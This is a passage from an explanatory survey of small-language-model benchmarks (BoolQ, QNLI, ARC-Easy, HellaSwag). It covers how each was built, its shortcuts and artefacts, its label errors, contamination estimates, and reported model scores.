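Another way to check whether a model is reading the passage is to change the question slightly so that the answer changes. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) does this for 70 BoolQ questions, producing 339 edited versions. One passage describes the White House as the home of every president since John Adams in 1800. The original question asks whether the president lives there (yes), and the edited one asks whether George Washington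 did (no). One person wrote the edits and another checked them.

The researchers then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a 2019 refinement of BERT, on BoolQ and tested it. It answered 86.1% of the original test questions correctly but only 71.1% of the edited ones. It answered every version correctly, including the original, for 59.0% of the 70 questions. Gardner and colleagues point out that such a test can only reveal a weakness. A model that passes may still fail on other edits.

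*More Bang for Your Buck* (Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal, 2020) also reports a 15-point drop for RoBERTa, on edited questions that were no harder for people. The test set is the same 339 questions, so this is probably the same result and shouldn't count as independent evidence. As a remedy, the researchers had crowdworkers change about 4,000 BoolQ questions by up to four words each, which gave a set of 17,000. Other workers then answered the new questions, and the researchers discarded any on which the workers disagreed or which the passage could not settle. For the same budget, assuming an edited question costs 60% as much as a new one, models trained on the edited set were 9% more robust to small changes than models trained on ordinary BoolQ questions, and 4.5% better on yes/no questions from another dataset.

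So at least part of RoBERTa's weakness came from patterns it learned from BoolQ's training questions. Most developers of small models now test without fine-tuning, and their models haven't learned those patterns. Their scores could drop by more or less than RoBERTa's 15 points.

Editing the passage seems to lower accuracy less. *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!* (2025) reports tests of BERT-type models on another reading dataset, SQuAD, after the kinds of edits that real articles undergo, including copy-editing and vandalism. All the models lost accuracy, but the loss was relatively small, and some edits helped. The loss was probably smaller because rewriting a passage usually doesn't change the answer, while Gardner and colleagues chose edits that usually would.

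### Questions the passage cannot answer

Clark and colleagues kept only questions with a "yes" or "no" label when they built BoolQ, and *Explainable Semantic Text Relations* (2025) describes the dataset as answerable by design. A model can therefore get a perfect score without being able to recognise that a passage lacks the answer, which an assistant searching a user's documents often needs to do.

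Rosenthal and colleagues had annotators check 2,378 validation questions, and the annotators marked 315 (13%) as unanswerable from the text. One asks whether US Nintendo 64 games work in Australia, but the text never mentions Australia. The different Wikipedia snapshot probably accounts for some of these cases.

Other questions have two defensible answers. The answer to "Do you need to say check in chess?" is "yes" in informal games, where players customarily announce it, and "no" in formal competitions, where they rarely do. Clark and colleagues had tried to limit such conflicts by giving the model one passage instead of the whole article, but here the one passage contains both answers. A good assistant would explain that the answer depends on the game, but BoolQ cannot reward that explanation.

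In 2022, Sulem and colleagues extended BoolQ into BoolQ-3L, which adds "I don't know" as a third answer. *SCENE* (2023) describes its validation set as 4,906 questions, a third of them unanswerable and added by retrieval. A model that never answers "I don't know" can score at most about 67% on it, even if it answers every other question correctly. Always answering "yes" would score about 41%, compared with 62% on the original. *SCENE* uses the set to test whether a model trained only on ordinary BoolQ can learn to abstain.

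*Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) extended SQuAD with more than 50,000 unanswerable questions that crowdworkers had written to look like answerable ones. A strong system for its time fell from 86% to 66% on F1, which measures word overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. A high score on answerable questions therefore doesn't imply that a model can recognise unanswerable ones, though this 2018 result is little evidence of how well current small models abstain.

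### How GLUE turned SQuAD into QNLI

SQuAD (the Stanford Question Answering Dataset) has about 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs. Its original task is to mark the words in the paragraph that answer the question. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) converted the dataset by pairing each question with every sentence of its paragraph and removing pairs with few words in common. A pair is positive if the sentence contains the answer.

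They also wanted to stop models from succeeding by word matching. They averaged the word vectors (lists of numbers that place words with similar meanings close together) in each question and each sentence, then measured how similar the averages were. They selected all the cases in which the sentence most similar to the question did not contain the answer, and an equal number in which the answer sentence was the most similar but another sentence came a close second.

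An invented example shows the effect. The question is "Who designed the lighthouse at Marrow Point?", and the paragraph includes these two sentences:

- "The lighthouse at Marrow Point guided ships past the reef for ninety years."
- "Anna Holt designed the tower at the Point after a storm in 1871."

The lighthouse sentence contains five of the question's seven words but not the answer, so the correct label is "no". The Anna Holt sentence contains four of the seven and answers the question, so its label is "yes". A model that relied on shared words would rank the wrong sentence higher. The model is also given each sentence without the rest of the paragraph, so it has to infer that "the tower" is probably the lighthouse.

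The version of QNLI now in use has 104,743 training pairs and 5,463 pairs each for validation and testing, according to PyTorch's *Source code for torchtext.datasets.qnli*. Half the pairs are positive, so the chance level and the majority baseline are both 50%.

### The ranking shortcut

The first release of QNLI had a flaw that let models solve an easier problem. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and write that an updated version removes the flaw, but they don't explain what it was or what they changed. Other papers from the period suggest that the easier problem was pairwise ranking.

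QNLI is meant to be a series of separate decisions, one for each pair. *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding* (2019) instead treats it as a choice between two sentences for the same question, one with the answer and one without. The model gives each sentence a relevance score and picks the higher. *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks* (2020) gives the formula. For a question $Q$, the probability of the correct sentence $A^{+}$ among the candidates is

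$$P(A^{+} \mid Q) = \frac{\exp(\mathrm{Rel}(Q, A^{+}))}{\sum_{A'} \exp(\mathrm{Rel}(Q, A'))}$$

where $\mathrm{Rel}$ is the relevance score and the sum runs over all the candidates. With two candidates, only the difference between their scores matters. Suppose a model gives the Anna Holt sentence a score of 2.0 and the lighthouse sentence 0.5, and that any score above zero counts as "contains the answer". Judged separately, both sentences get a "yes", and one of those is wrong. Judged by ranking, the Anna Holt sentence wins and the lighthouse sentence gets a "no", so both are right. The model never has to decide how relevant a sentence must be to count as an answer.

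Ranking also relies on knowing that exactly one of the two sentences is correct. This follows from how the dataset was built, and someone looking for an answer in a real document wouldn't know it. The 2019 paper that introduced the method reports a significant gain in accuracy over judging each sentence separately. Other teams also used the method, and *FreeLB* (2019) describes finding the pairs by looking for identical questions.

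*RoBERTa* (2019) reports that recent entries on the GLUE leaderboard took candidate sentences from the training set and compared them with one another, which "significantly simplifies the task". RoBERTa's own leaderboard entry used this ranking method, but the paper gives validation results for ordinary classification so that readers can compare them with BERT's.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *The Microsoft Toolkit of Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, list "QNLI v1.0" as a ranking task and the current QNLI as classification. This strongly suggests that ranking was the flaw in the first release. Leaderboard scores from 2018 or 2019 may belong to the easier task, so anyone comparing a new model with them should check both the version and the method.

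### What word matching achieves

Wang and colleagues selected the questions in QNLI so that choosing the sentence most similar to the question would be right for only half of them. But individual words are still useful clues. A simple classifier that Wang and colleagues trained on the averaged word vectors of the question and the sentence, with no information about word order, scored 72.1% on the test set. Such a classifier can learn, for example, that "who" goes with sentences that contain people's names, which would be enough for the lighthouse question.

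Their best model, which did use word order, reached 79.8%. The Microsoft toolkit paper reports that BERT later reached 91.1% after fine-tuning. For a fine-tuned model, 72% is therefore a more realistic baseline than 50%. This applies to SLM-Bench, which fine-tunes small models before scoring them on QNLI. A model tested without fine-tuning has had no chance to learn these patterns from QNLI's training set, so 50% is still the natural baseline for it.

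BoolQ is much less vulnerable to word matching. Clark and colleagues tried simple classifiers based on the words that the question and passage share, and none beat the majority baseline. "Yes" was more common when more words matched, but it was still the answer to 51% of the questions that shared no words with their passage.

### Two different skills

The Sharks question shows how the two tasks differ. In QNLI, that question paired with the sentence about the 2016 finals would be labeled "yes", because the sentence contains the information needed to answer the question. In BoolQ the answer is "no", because the team lost. A model could be good at finding the right sentence and still misread what it implies.

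Clark and colleagues tested how much learning to find answers in a text, as in QNLI, helps a model with BoolQ. A recurrent network (an older type of language model) trained only on BoolQ reached 69.6% accuracy. Training it on QNLI first raised this to 71.4%, and training it first on MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one statement supports or contradicts another, raised it to 75.6%. This result comes from one small 2019 network, so the size of the gap may not hold for current models. Still, it is a reason not to use a QNLI score as a substitute for a BoolQ score when a paper reports only one of them.

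## ARC-Easy: school science questions

ARC-Easy gives the model a science question and, nearly always, four possible answers. Unlike BoolQ and QNLI, it provides no text to read, so the model has to know the science already. Peter Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) published it in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* as the larger part of the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC). AI2 is the Allen Institute for AI. Peter Clark is a different researcher from Christopher Clark, who worked on BoolQ.

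ARC is unrelated to ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule for transforming coloured grids. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. For example, *A Partition Cover Approach to Tokenization* (2025) describes ARC-Easy as a subset of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, though it cites the right paper.

### Real exams, sorted by machine

ARC has 7,787 questions, all from school tests for grades 3 to 9, about age eight to the early teens. About two-thirds come from a partner that Clark and colleagues do not name, and most of the rest come from American state exams. None of the questions needs a diagram. Easy questions average 19 words, and their answer options average fewer than four.

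Clark and colleagues ran two simple programs on all the questions. The 2,590 questions that both programs got wrong became the Challenge set, and the 5,197 that at least one program got right became the Easy set. "Easy" therefore does not mean that the questions are for younger pupils, and grade 8 supplies 41% of each set. The Easy set has 2,251 questions for training, 570 for validation and 2,376 for testing.

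Both programs rely on the same 280 GB of web text. The retrieval solver looks for a sentence that states the answer. One question is "Which property of air does a barometer measure?", with the options speed, pressure, humidity and temperature. The solver handles it in four steps:

1. It joins the question and one option and sends them to a search engine as a query.
2. It takes the top-ranked sentence that shares at least one meaningful word with the question and at least one with the option.
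3. It records the search engine's score for that sentence.
4. It does the same for the other options and picks the one with the highest score.

The web text contains several sentences saying that barometers measure air pressure, so the solver picks "pressure".

The word-association solver doesn't look for a statement. It measures how much more often words from the question appear near words from an option than they would by chance. The measure is pointwise mutual information (PMI):

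$$\mathrm{PMI}(x, y) = \log \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The top of the fraction is the probability of finding $x$ and $y$ within ten words of each other, and the bottom is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "barometer" has a probability of one in a million and "pressure" one in ten thousand. If they were unrelated, the probability of finding them together would be one in ten billion. If the actual probability is one in five million, they occur together 2,000 times as often as that, and the PMI is the natural logarithm of 2,000, about 7.6. An unrelated pair has a PMI of zero.

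The solver splits the question and each option into single words, two- and three-word phrases, and pairs of words with a gap between them. It computes the PMI of every question piece with every option piece, averages the results for each option and picks the option with the highest average. It also gets the barometer question right.

Both solvers fail on "Which property of a mineral can be determined just by looking at it?", so the question is in the Challenge set. The answer is lustre, and the other options are mass, weight and hardness. No sentence in the web text resembles "lustre can be determined by looking at something", and "mineral" is strongly associated with hardness and mass. A person answers by combining the facts that lustre is the way a surface shines and that shine is visible.

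### What a high score shows

Clark and colleagues in effect selected the Easy set to be answerable by search or word association. On its test questions the retrieval solver scores 74.5% and the word-association solver 77.8%. Since at least one of them got each question right, both must have been right on roughly half. (*A Partition Cover Approach to Tokenization* is wrong on this too, since it describes the set as the questions that both solvers answered.)

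A language model learns from its training text which words go together, and it can answer many of these questions from those associations. A high ARC-Easy score is therefore good evidence that a model has stored a lot of school science, but weak evidence that it can reason with that knowledge. Srivastava, Cao and Wang (2025), in *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models*, similarly considered ARC to depend more on recalling facts, so they asked models to reason step by step on some of their mathematics tests but not on ARC.

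Some Easy questions probably need reasoning, because the solvers could have answered them correctly by luck. If two solvers guess independently among four options, there is a 44% chance that at least one is right, so questions beyond both solvers must sometimes have ended up in the Easy set. The total score doesn't separate these questions from the ones that need only a remembered fact.

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found another sign that familiar phrases matter. They scored answers by raw probability and by a calibrated score, a form of PMI between the question and the answer, using four sizes of GPT-3 from 2.7 to 175 billion parameters. Raw probability did better on the Easy set for all four, by 6 to 10 points, and the calibrated score did better on the Challenge set, by 5 to 9 points. They found many stock answers among the Easy questions, such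 as clouds forming when ocean water evaporates and condenses. Raw probability favours such phrases, which are often the right answers on the Easy set.

### Scores from 2018 to 2026

The best of the other systems that Clark and colleagues tried in 2018 scored about 61% on the Easy set. The retrieval solver scored 62.6% with a new collection of 14 million science sentences. That is a fairer figure than its 74.5%, because the solver had not used those sentences to define the set. The table compares these systems with models from 2024 that Srivastava and colleagues tested. Those models wrote answers freely, and GPT-4o judged whether each was right.

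| System | Year | Easy | Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| Retrieval solver, new sentences | 2018 | 62.6% | 20.3% |
| TupleInference, which matches questions to extracted facts | 2018 | 60.8% | 23.8% |
| DGEM, a neural network | 2018 | 59.0% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 2024 | 62.5% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 2024 | 67.2% | 47.5% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 2024 | 75.0% | 54.2% |
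| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 2024 | 87.6% | 73.8% |
| Phi-3.5, 3.8 billion | 2024 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 2024 | 96.0% | 90.5% |

The smallest Qwen2.5 model does no better than a 2018 search program on the Easy set, but beats it by 24 points on the Challenge set. Training can matter more than size, as Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters leads the slightly larger SmolLM2 by more than 12 points on the Easy set.

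*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) reports that Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters reaches about 97% on ARC-Easy after fine-tuning, which is a rough guide to the practical ceiling. Phi-3.5 and the largest Qwen2.5 model in the table come within about two points of that without fine-tuning.

Models with 2 billion parameters or fewer can still score high. *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) reports 75.4% for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, 80.8% for Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion and 91.0% for Qwen3.5 with 2 billion. These scores are for 3,530 test questions, which matches the size of the Easy and Challenge sets combined. Even if the 2-billion-parameter model made all its errors on Easy questions, it would score at least 86% on the Easy set.

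Weaker models have much more room to improve. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) reports 38.9% for a small GPT-2-style model (GPT-2 is OpenAI's 2019 model), which is above chance but far below the 2018 retrieval solver's score. ARC-Easy is therefore most useful for comparing models below about a billion parameters, or early versions of larger ones.

The way researchers score the answers can distort such comparisons. Srivastava and colleagues had people check 100 ARC-Easy answers from SmolLM2, and 75 were right. A program that searched the replies for a fixed pattern counted only 8 as right, and lm-eval gave the model 70%. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the human check gave 93, the pattern search 3 and lm-eval 82. An implausibly low ARC-Easy score is therefore more likely to come from the scoring method than from a lack of science knowledge.

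The other is the number of questions. *Byte Patches versus BPE at Matched Data* (2026) uses only the 570 validation questions and describes its margins of error as wide. At 75% accuracy, the margin is about 3.6 points either way on the validation set and 1.7 points on the full test set. A two-point difference on the validation set is therefore well within the margin of error.

### Answering without the question

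The wording of the options provides a small clue to the correct answer. Holtzman and colleagues also had GPT-3 pick the most likely option without seeing the question. It scored 31.6% on the Easy set at 2.7 billion parameters and 36.2% at 175 billion, against a chance level of 25%. On the Challenge set it scored 21% to 23%, slightly below chance. This pattern fits their finding about stock answers. The effect is small compared with the 50.4% that the 2.7-billion-parameter version scored with the question.

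Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, ran a better-known version of this test on ARC-Challenge rather than ARC-Easy. They showed four models all the answer options at once, without the question. Across ARC-Challenge, MMLU and HellaSwag, the models beat the majority baseline in 11 of 12 cases. Larger models tended to do better, so the problem is probably milder for models that fit on a phone.

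A model that answers correctly without seeing the question may still be using knowledge of science. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025), a follow-up study, reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC questions from the options alone. The researchers also read the written reasoning of three other models, and some of it was shallow. For one question about demonstrating an exothermic reaction, a model chose the car engine because the other options belonged in a kitchen, and it failed when the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove. But the models often inferred the missing question from the options. When a model did this and chose the correct answer, its inferred question matched the real one 83% of the time. Inferring a question from its options takes knowledge of science, though it isn't the skill the exam was meant to test.

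### Exam questions on the web

A more serious problem with ARC-Easy is contamination, because old exam questions circulate online. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched several large text collections for 1,000 of the test questions. They cut each question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and counted it as contaminated if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the collection. By this measure, 32.3% of the questions were contaminated in DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte collection of web text for training language models. The figure was 1.5% for the Pile, an older and much smaller collection, and 5.4% and 9.5% for two unfiltered web crawls from 2025.

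Across the 24 benchmarks the researchers studied, about 83% of the contaminated questions in DCLM-baseline appeared with the correct answer in the same form. Others appeared without it, including an ARC-Easy question about the best unit for the distance between galaxies.

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) found only eight contaminated ARC-Easy questions in the same collection. The count is probably so much lower because the search covered a sample of at most a million documents and looked for runs of 13 matching words. A question that appears on a handful of pages will usually be missing from such a sample. The 32.3% is therefore the better estimate of what a model trained on the whole collection could have seen. It doesn't directly measure the effect on scores, since a very small model may not remember a page it saw once.

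### Answer keys and option counts

Clark and colleagues give no error rate for the answer key, but it comes from the examiners, so it is probably more reliable than BoolQ's single-annotator labels. Qwen3 reaches 97% after fine-tuning, which also suggests that at most about 3% of the answers are wrong, unless the model has learned some of the mistakes.

The few questions with three or five options hardly affect the chance level. *MIRA* (2026) counts 18 of them among the 3,548 ARC test questions. *MIRA* kept these questions, but Balepur and colleagues left them out, so some papers report 3,530 questions instead of 3,548.

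### Why papers also report ARC-Challenge

Clark and colleagues split the questions because they thought a single combined score would be misleading. Simple algorithms could already answer many exam questions, so a rising average might reflect progress only on the easy ones. None of their systems did significantly better than guessing on the Challenge set.

Models also have more room to improve on the Challenge set. Llama 3.2 1B scores 20 points lower on it than on the Easy set, and Qwen2.5 7B scores 5.5 points lower.

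The Easy and Challenge scores don't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning, because the Challenge set is just the questions that two programs both got wrong. Some of those questions were hard because the programs searched badly. In *A Systematic Classification of Knowledge, Reasoning, and Context within the ARC Dataset* (Boratko, Padigela and colleagues, 2018), a reading-comprehension model answered 7 of 47 Challenge questions correctly when given sentences from an automatic search, and 27 when given sentences that people had picked out.

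Boratko and colleagues also had at least three annotators label each of 192 Challenge questions with the types of knowledge and reasoning it needed. The annotators all agreed on the main type of knowledge for 64 questions, but on the main type of reasoning for only 27. The paper reports a Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, of 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. The second figure must be a miscalculation, because kappa cannot fall below −0.5 with three or more annotators, but the counts also show less agreement on reasoning. If people can't agree on what kind of reasoning a Challenge question needs, a higher Challenge score doesn't show which kind of reasoning a model has improved at. The study did not cover the Easy questions.

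## HellaSwag: choosing what happens next

A HellaSwag question gives the model the start of a short text and four possible endings. One ending comes from the original text, and a language model wrote the other three. In one question, a bearded man talks to a camera and pulls faces. In the correct ending, he holds up a razor and begins to shave. In one of the wrong endings, he eats on a ladder while still talking. The test needs much less factual knowledge than ARC-Easy. It is meant to measure common sense about how events unfold, but a model can also do well by noticing which endings a machine wrote.

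### SWAG, the forerunner

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018) introduced this kind of question in *SWAG*. They took pairs of consecutive captions from YouTube clips and films, using the first caption and the opening noun phrase of the second as the context and the rest of the second as the correct ending. People scored 88% on the resulting 113,000 questions, and the best program scored 59.2%.

Google's BERT, which also did well on BoolQ, soon reached 86.7% on SWAG after fine-tuning. To find out what it had learned, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, retrained and tested it on altered versions of SWAG. BERT scored 74.8% when they deleted the context and left only the endings, and 60.4% when they also shuffled the words within each ending. Chance level was 25%.

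Without the context, BERT therefore kept about four-fifths of its lead over random guessing. It had mostly learned to tell human-written endings from machine-written ones. Trichelair, Emami and colleagues (2018) independently ran the same comparison in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks* and got 80.9% with the context and 70.0% without it. Their scores are lower, but the drop of about 11 points is almost the same.

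An early sign of the problem appeared in the SWAG paper, where the best program given only the endings scored 43.6%, well above chance. The researchers warned that subtle artefacts probably remained.

### How adversarial filtering works

Zellers and colleagues designed SWAG to avoid such artefacts. When people write wrong answers, they tend to leave patterns that a classifier can learn, such as favourite words or typical lengths. SWAG's makers had a language model write the wrong answers instead, and then removed the ones that were easy to spot. They called this adversarial filtering. It needs a generator, which writes candidate endings, and a discriminator, which is a classifier that tries to tell the candidates from the real ending. For SWAG it worked like this:

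1. The generator wrote 1,023 candidate endings for each context, and the program assigned nine of them to the question as wrong answers.
2. The program split the questions at random, with 80% for training and 20% for testing.
3. It trained the discriminator on the first part to give real endings higher scores than generated ones.
4. In the second part, it looked for easy wrong answers, meaning those that scored lower than the real ending. It replaced two per question with unused candidates that scored higher.
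5. It made a new random split, trained the discriminator again and repeated the process until the discriminator's accuracy stopped falling.

If $f$ is the discriminator's score, $x_i^{+}$ is the real ending of question $i$, and $x_{i,j}^{-}$ is wrong ending $j$ from the assigned set $A_i$, the easy wrong endings are

$$A_i^{\text{easy}} = \{\, j \in A_i : f(x_i^{+}) > f(x_{i,j}^{-}) \,\}$$

and a candidate $k$ can replace $j$ only if $f(x_{i,k}^{-}) > f(x_{i,j}^{-})$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the real ending scores 0.7 and one wrong ending scores 0.2. The program might swap the wrong ending for one that scores 0.6. Over many rounds, the wrong endings come to look as real as the right one, but only to that discriminator.

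SWAG's discriminator combined four small classifiers that used stylistic features such as length, word choice and how predictable the text was. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to nearly 25%. Crowdworkers then saw each context with the real ending and five surviving candidates. They picked the best two endings and marked any gibberish, and the researchers used these ratings to choose the final answers.

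The weak point of SWAG was its generator, an LSTM (an older type of language model). In 2019, Zellers and colleagues reran the filter with the large version of BERT as the discriminator. BERT's accuracy on the LSTM's endings never fell below about 75%, because none of the candidates looked human enough. Its accuracy fell below 30% on endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, released in 2018.

### Building HellaSwag

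HellaSwag uses GPT as the generator and BERT-Large as the discriminator. It keeps the ActivityNet video captions from SWAG, drops the film captions and adds passages from WikiHow, a website of how-to articles. In a WikiHow question, a model might have to continue advice on making an excuse for unfinished homework.

The HellaSwag paper tested WikiHow endings of one, two and three sentences. After filtering, BERT's accuracy settled at about 35% for one sentence, 40% for two and 50% for three. Longer endings were easier for BERT because a longer text gives more evidence that a machine wrote it.

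Longer endings also help people. The ActivityNet endings averaged 13 tokens, and people chose correctly only 60% of the time before any human checking. The two-sentence WikiHow endings averaged 41 tokens, and people scored 93.5%. The extra length gave GPT about three times as many chances to make a visible mistake. Zellers and colleagues chose two sentences as a compromise, a "Goldilocks zone" where people could usually see the mistakes but BERT often could not.

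Crowdworkers then rated six endings per question, one real and five generated. The researchers replaced generated endings that workers found realistic and repeated the check, which raised human accuracy on the ActivityNet questions to 94%. They kept the 25,000 ActivityNet contexts and 45,000 WikiHow contexts on which workers most reliably chose the real ending. The final scores compare with SWAG's as follows:

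| | SWAG | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| ESIM+ELMo, the best program on SWAG in 2018 | 59.2% | 33.3% |
| BERT-Large, fine-tuned | 86.7% | 47.3% |
| People, majority vote of five | 88.0% | 95.6% |

BERT had learned little from SWAG that helped with the new questions. After training on SWAG, it scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag.

The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag is a majority vote, which is usually more accurate than a single person. On SWAG, one worker scored 82.8%, about five points below the majority vote of five workers. One person would probably score below 95.6% on HellaSwag too, so the gap between an ordinary reader and a model that scores 90% may be smaller than 5.6 points.

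### Why the filter no longer protects the test

Adversarial filtering made HellaSwag hard for the models of 2019 by removing the wrong endings that BERT-Large could spot, but a better model can spot others. The GPT model that wrote the wrong endings was small and weak by current standards, and the researchers sampled each word according to its probability. This kept the style varied but also let in odd words and broken sentences. A newer model gives such text a low probability, so it tends to prefer the human-written ending.

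Two wrong endings from the HellaSwag paper show the difference. One advises drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. The sentence is fluent, and a model needs to know traffic rules to reject it. The other, from the homework question, suggests that an excuse may be more believable if the pupil is flying at high speed on a plane and needs a traffic report. BERT chose it, probably because it shares the topic of technology with the context. A stronger model can reject it simply because it makes no sense.

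Scoring has also changed, and most developers now use log-likelihood, which measures how probable each ending is as ordinary text. The filter was a defence against classifiers fine-tuned on the dataset, and this probability was never tested directly in the filtering.

To study what would happen as models improved, Zellers and colleagues built a version of the WikiHow questions with BERT-Base as the filter and tested it with BERT-Large, which has three times as many parameters. BERT-Large scored 63%, and they concluded that a stronger model wasn't enough to solve the task. Extrapolating from the computing power used for existing models, they estimated that human-level accuracy would take a billion GPU-hours, more than 100,000 years on one graphics card, unless algorithms improved.

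Progress was much faster. StableLM 2, with only 1.6 billion parameters, already scored 70.3% in the 2024 OLMES tests.

Zellers and colleagues wanted researchers to build a new version of HellaSwag with the best available generator and discriminator whenever models solved the old one. Developers have mostly kept using the 2019 questions. *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model* (2025) uses HellaSwag as one of its three tests for models on edge devices. *Chain-based Distillation for Effective Initialization of Variable-Sized Small Language Models* (May 2026) still describes the dataset as a significant challenge for language models because of its adversarial filtering.

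### Errors in the questions

Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025), in *What the HellaSwag?*, had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 public validation questions, which most developers use as the test set. About a third of these questions come from ActivityNet and the rest from WikiHow. Claude found each problem in these shares of them:

| Problem | All questions | ActivityNet | WikiHow |
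|---|---|---|---|
| Language errors in the context | 39.7% | 95.7% | 12.9% |
| Language errors in the wrong endings | 39.4% | 43.5% | 37.5% |
| Nonsensical wrong endings | 84.5% | 71.1% | 90.9% |
| More than one acceptable answer | 21.1% | 31.3% | 16.3% |

These are one model's judgements, so the shares are only estimates.

The ActivityNet questions had more of every problem in the table except nonsensical wrong endings. Almost all their contexts contained language errors. Chizhov and colleagues attribute these errors to GPT, probably wrongly, because the contexts are existing video captions and GPT wrote only the wrong endings.

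In an earlier check in 2023, the data-labelling company Surge AI had its workers review 300 random validation questions. They counted a question as faulty if another ending was at least as good as the official one, or if a reader could rule out a wrong ending without seeing the context. They found faults in 107 questions, or 36%. Given the sample size, the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 41%.

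One faulty question is about men playing lacrosse. The official answer has them running from side to side of the "ield", a typo for "field". Another ending has them running around a field playing lacrosse, which fits at least as well.

Claude reported nonsensical wrong endings in about 85% of questions, and Surge AI's second criterion should have covered most of them. The workers flagged far fewer, even with both criteria combined. They may have missed some, but Claude probably also called an ending nonsensical more readily than people would.

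### The question-removed test

Flawed wording matters most if it lets a model choose the right ending without using the context. The question-removed test, which researchers also ran on BoolQ and ARC, checks for this by showing the model only the endings. A score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing, would mean that the endings contain no clues. A much higher score would mean that they do contain clues or that the model has seen them before.

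The test has two versions. Zellers and colleagues retrained BERT on the endings, which reveals any pattern that a model could learn from thousands of examples. Chizhov and colleagues used models without fine-tuning and compared the probabilities of the endings, which shows which endings a model already rates as more likely. The second version is closer to how developers now score small models. In the ActivityNet questions, Chizhov and colleagues kept the first words of the unfinished sentence, such as "He", because the endings continue from them.

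For Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters, the results for every 100 questions were:

- It chose the right ending both with and without the context in 43.
- It chose the same wrong ending both times in 26.
- It was right only with the context in 19.
- It was right only without the context in 4.
- It chose two different wrong endings in 7.

(The total is 99 because of rounding.) Llama therefore scored 43 + 19 = 62% with the context and 43 + 4 = 47% without it. Its lead over guessing fell from 37 points to 22, so only 15 points depended on the text that the ending was supposed to follow.

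Other models show the same pattern. Their accuracies come from adding up the same categories, so they may be off by a point:

| Model | With context | Without context | Same choice both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 46% | 37% | 71% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 59% | 44% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 62% | 47% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 66% | 48% | 69% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 70% | 52% | 71% |
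| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 87% | 65% | 74% |

On average, deleting the context left about 68% of Llama's choices unchanged. If its choices with and without the context were unrelated but had the same accuracies, they would still match on about 36% of the questions, assuming that its mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong endings. An unchanged choice also doesn't prove that the model didn't use the context, because the context may have supported the ending it chose without it. The accuracy without the context is therefore easier to interpret than the 68%.

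Chizhov and colleagues also gave the models only the endings, and all ten chose correctly on 18% of the questions. Ten models guessing independently would all be right on about one question in a million, so something about the right ending evidently stands out in these questions.

Replacing the context with the dummy text "Lorem ipsum" gave similar results. Llama scored about 49%, and 67% of its choices stayed the same. The result is therefore less likely to come from the unusual form of a prompt with no context.

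Scores without the context also depend on the answer format. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 scored 65% by log-likelihood, but 50% when it saw all four endings together and wrote the number of its choice. Qwen 2.5, at the same size, still scored 70% when it wrote its answer, so written answers do not reliably remove the problem.

### Length as a clue

Length is one clue that a model can use without the context. Llama 3.2 1B chose correctly in 72% of the questions where the right ending was the longest, and in 59% of those where a wrong ending was the longest. This gap appeared even though the scoring divided each ending's total score by its number of tokens.

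In half of the questions, the shortest ending is more than 17% shorter than the longest. Length may not explain all of the 13-point gap in accuracy, since questions with long correct endings may differ in other ways.

### Could the models have seen the answers?

Contamination may also explain why models do well without the context. The validation questions are public, and the correct endings of the WikiHow questions come from public web pages. A model that has memorized a page might give the real ending a high probability even without the context.

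Chizhov and colleagues tested this explanation by looking at models' wrong answers. Llama chose the same wrong ending with and without the context in 26% of all questions, and Pythia did so in 39%. A model that had memorised the test would have chosen the right endings, so memorisation cannot explain these wrong answers. It could still explain some of the 47% of questions that Llama answered correctly without the context.

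Estimates of how much of HellaSwag is contaminated range from about 8% to 85%. Meta's report on Llama 2 counted 848 of the 10,042 validation questions, or 8.4%, and *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) found 8.3% with a different method. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), also from Meta, reported 85%, but it used a much looser criterion based on the share of a question's tokens that belong to any run of eight tokens found in the training data.

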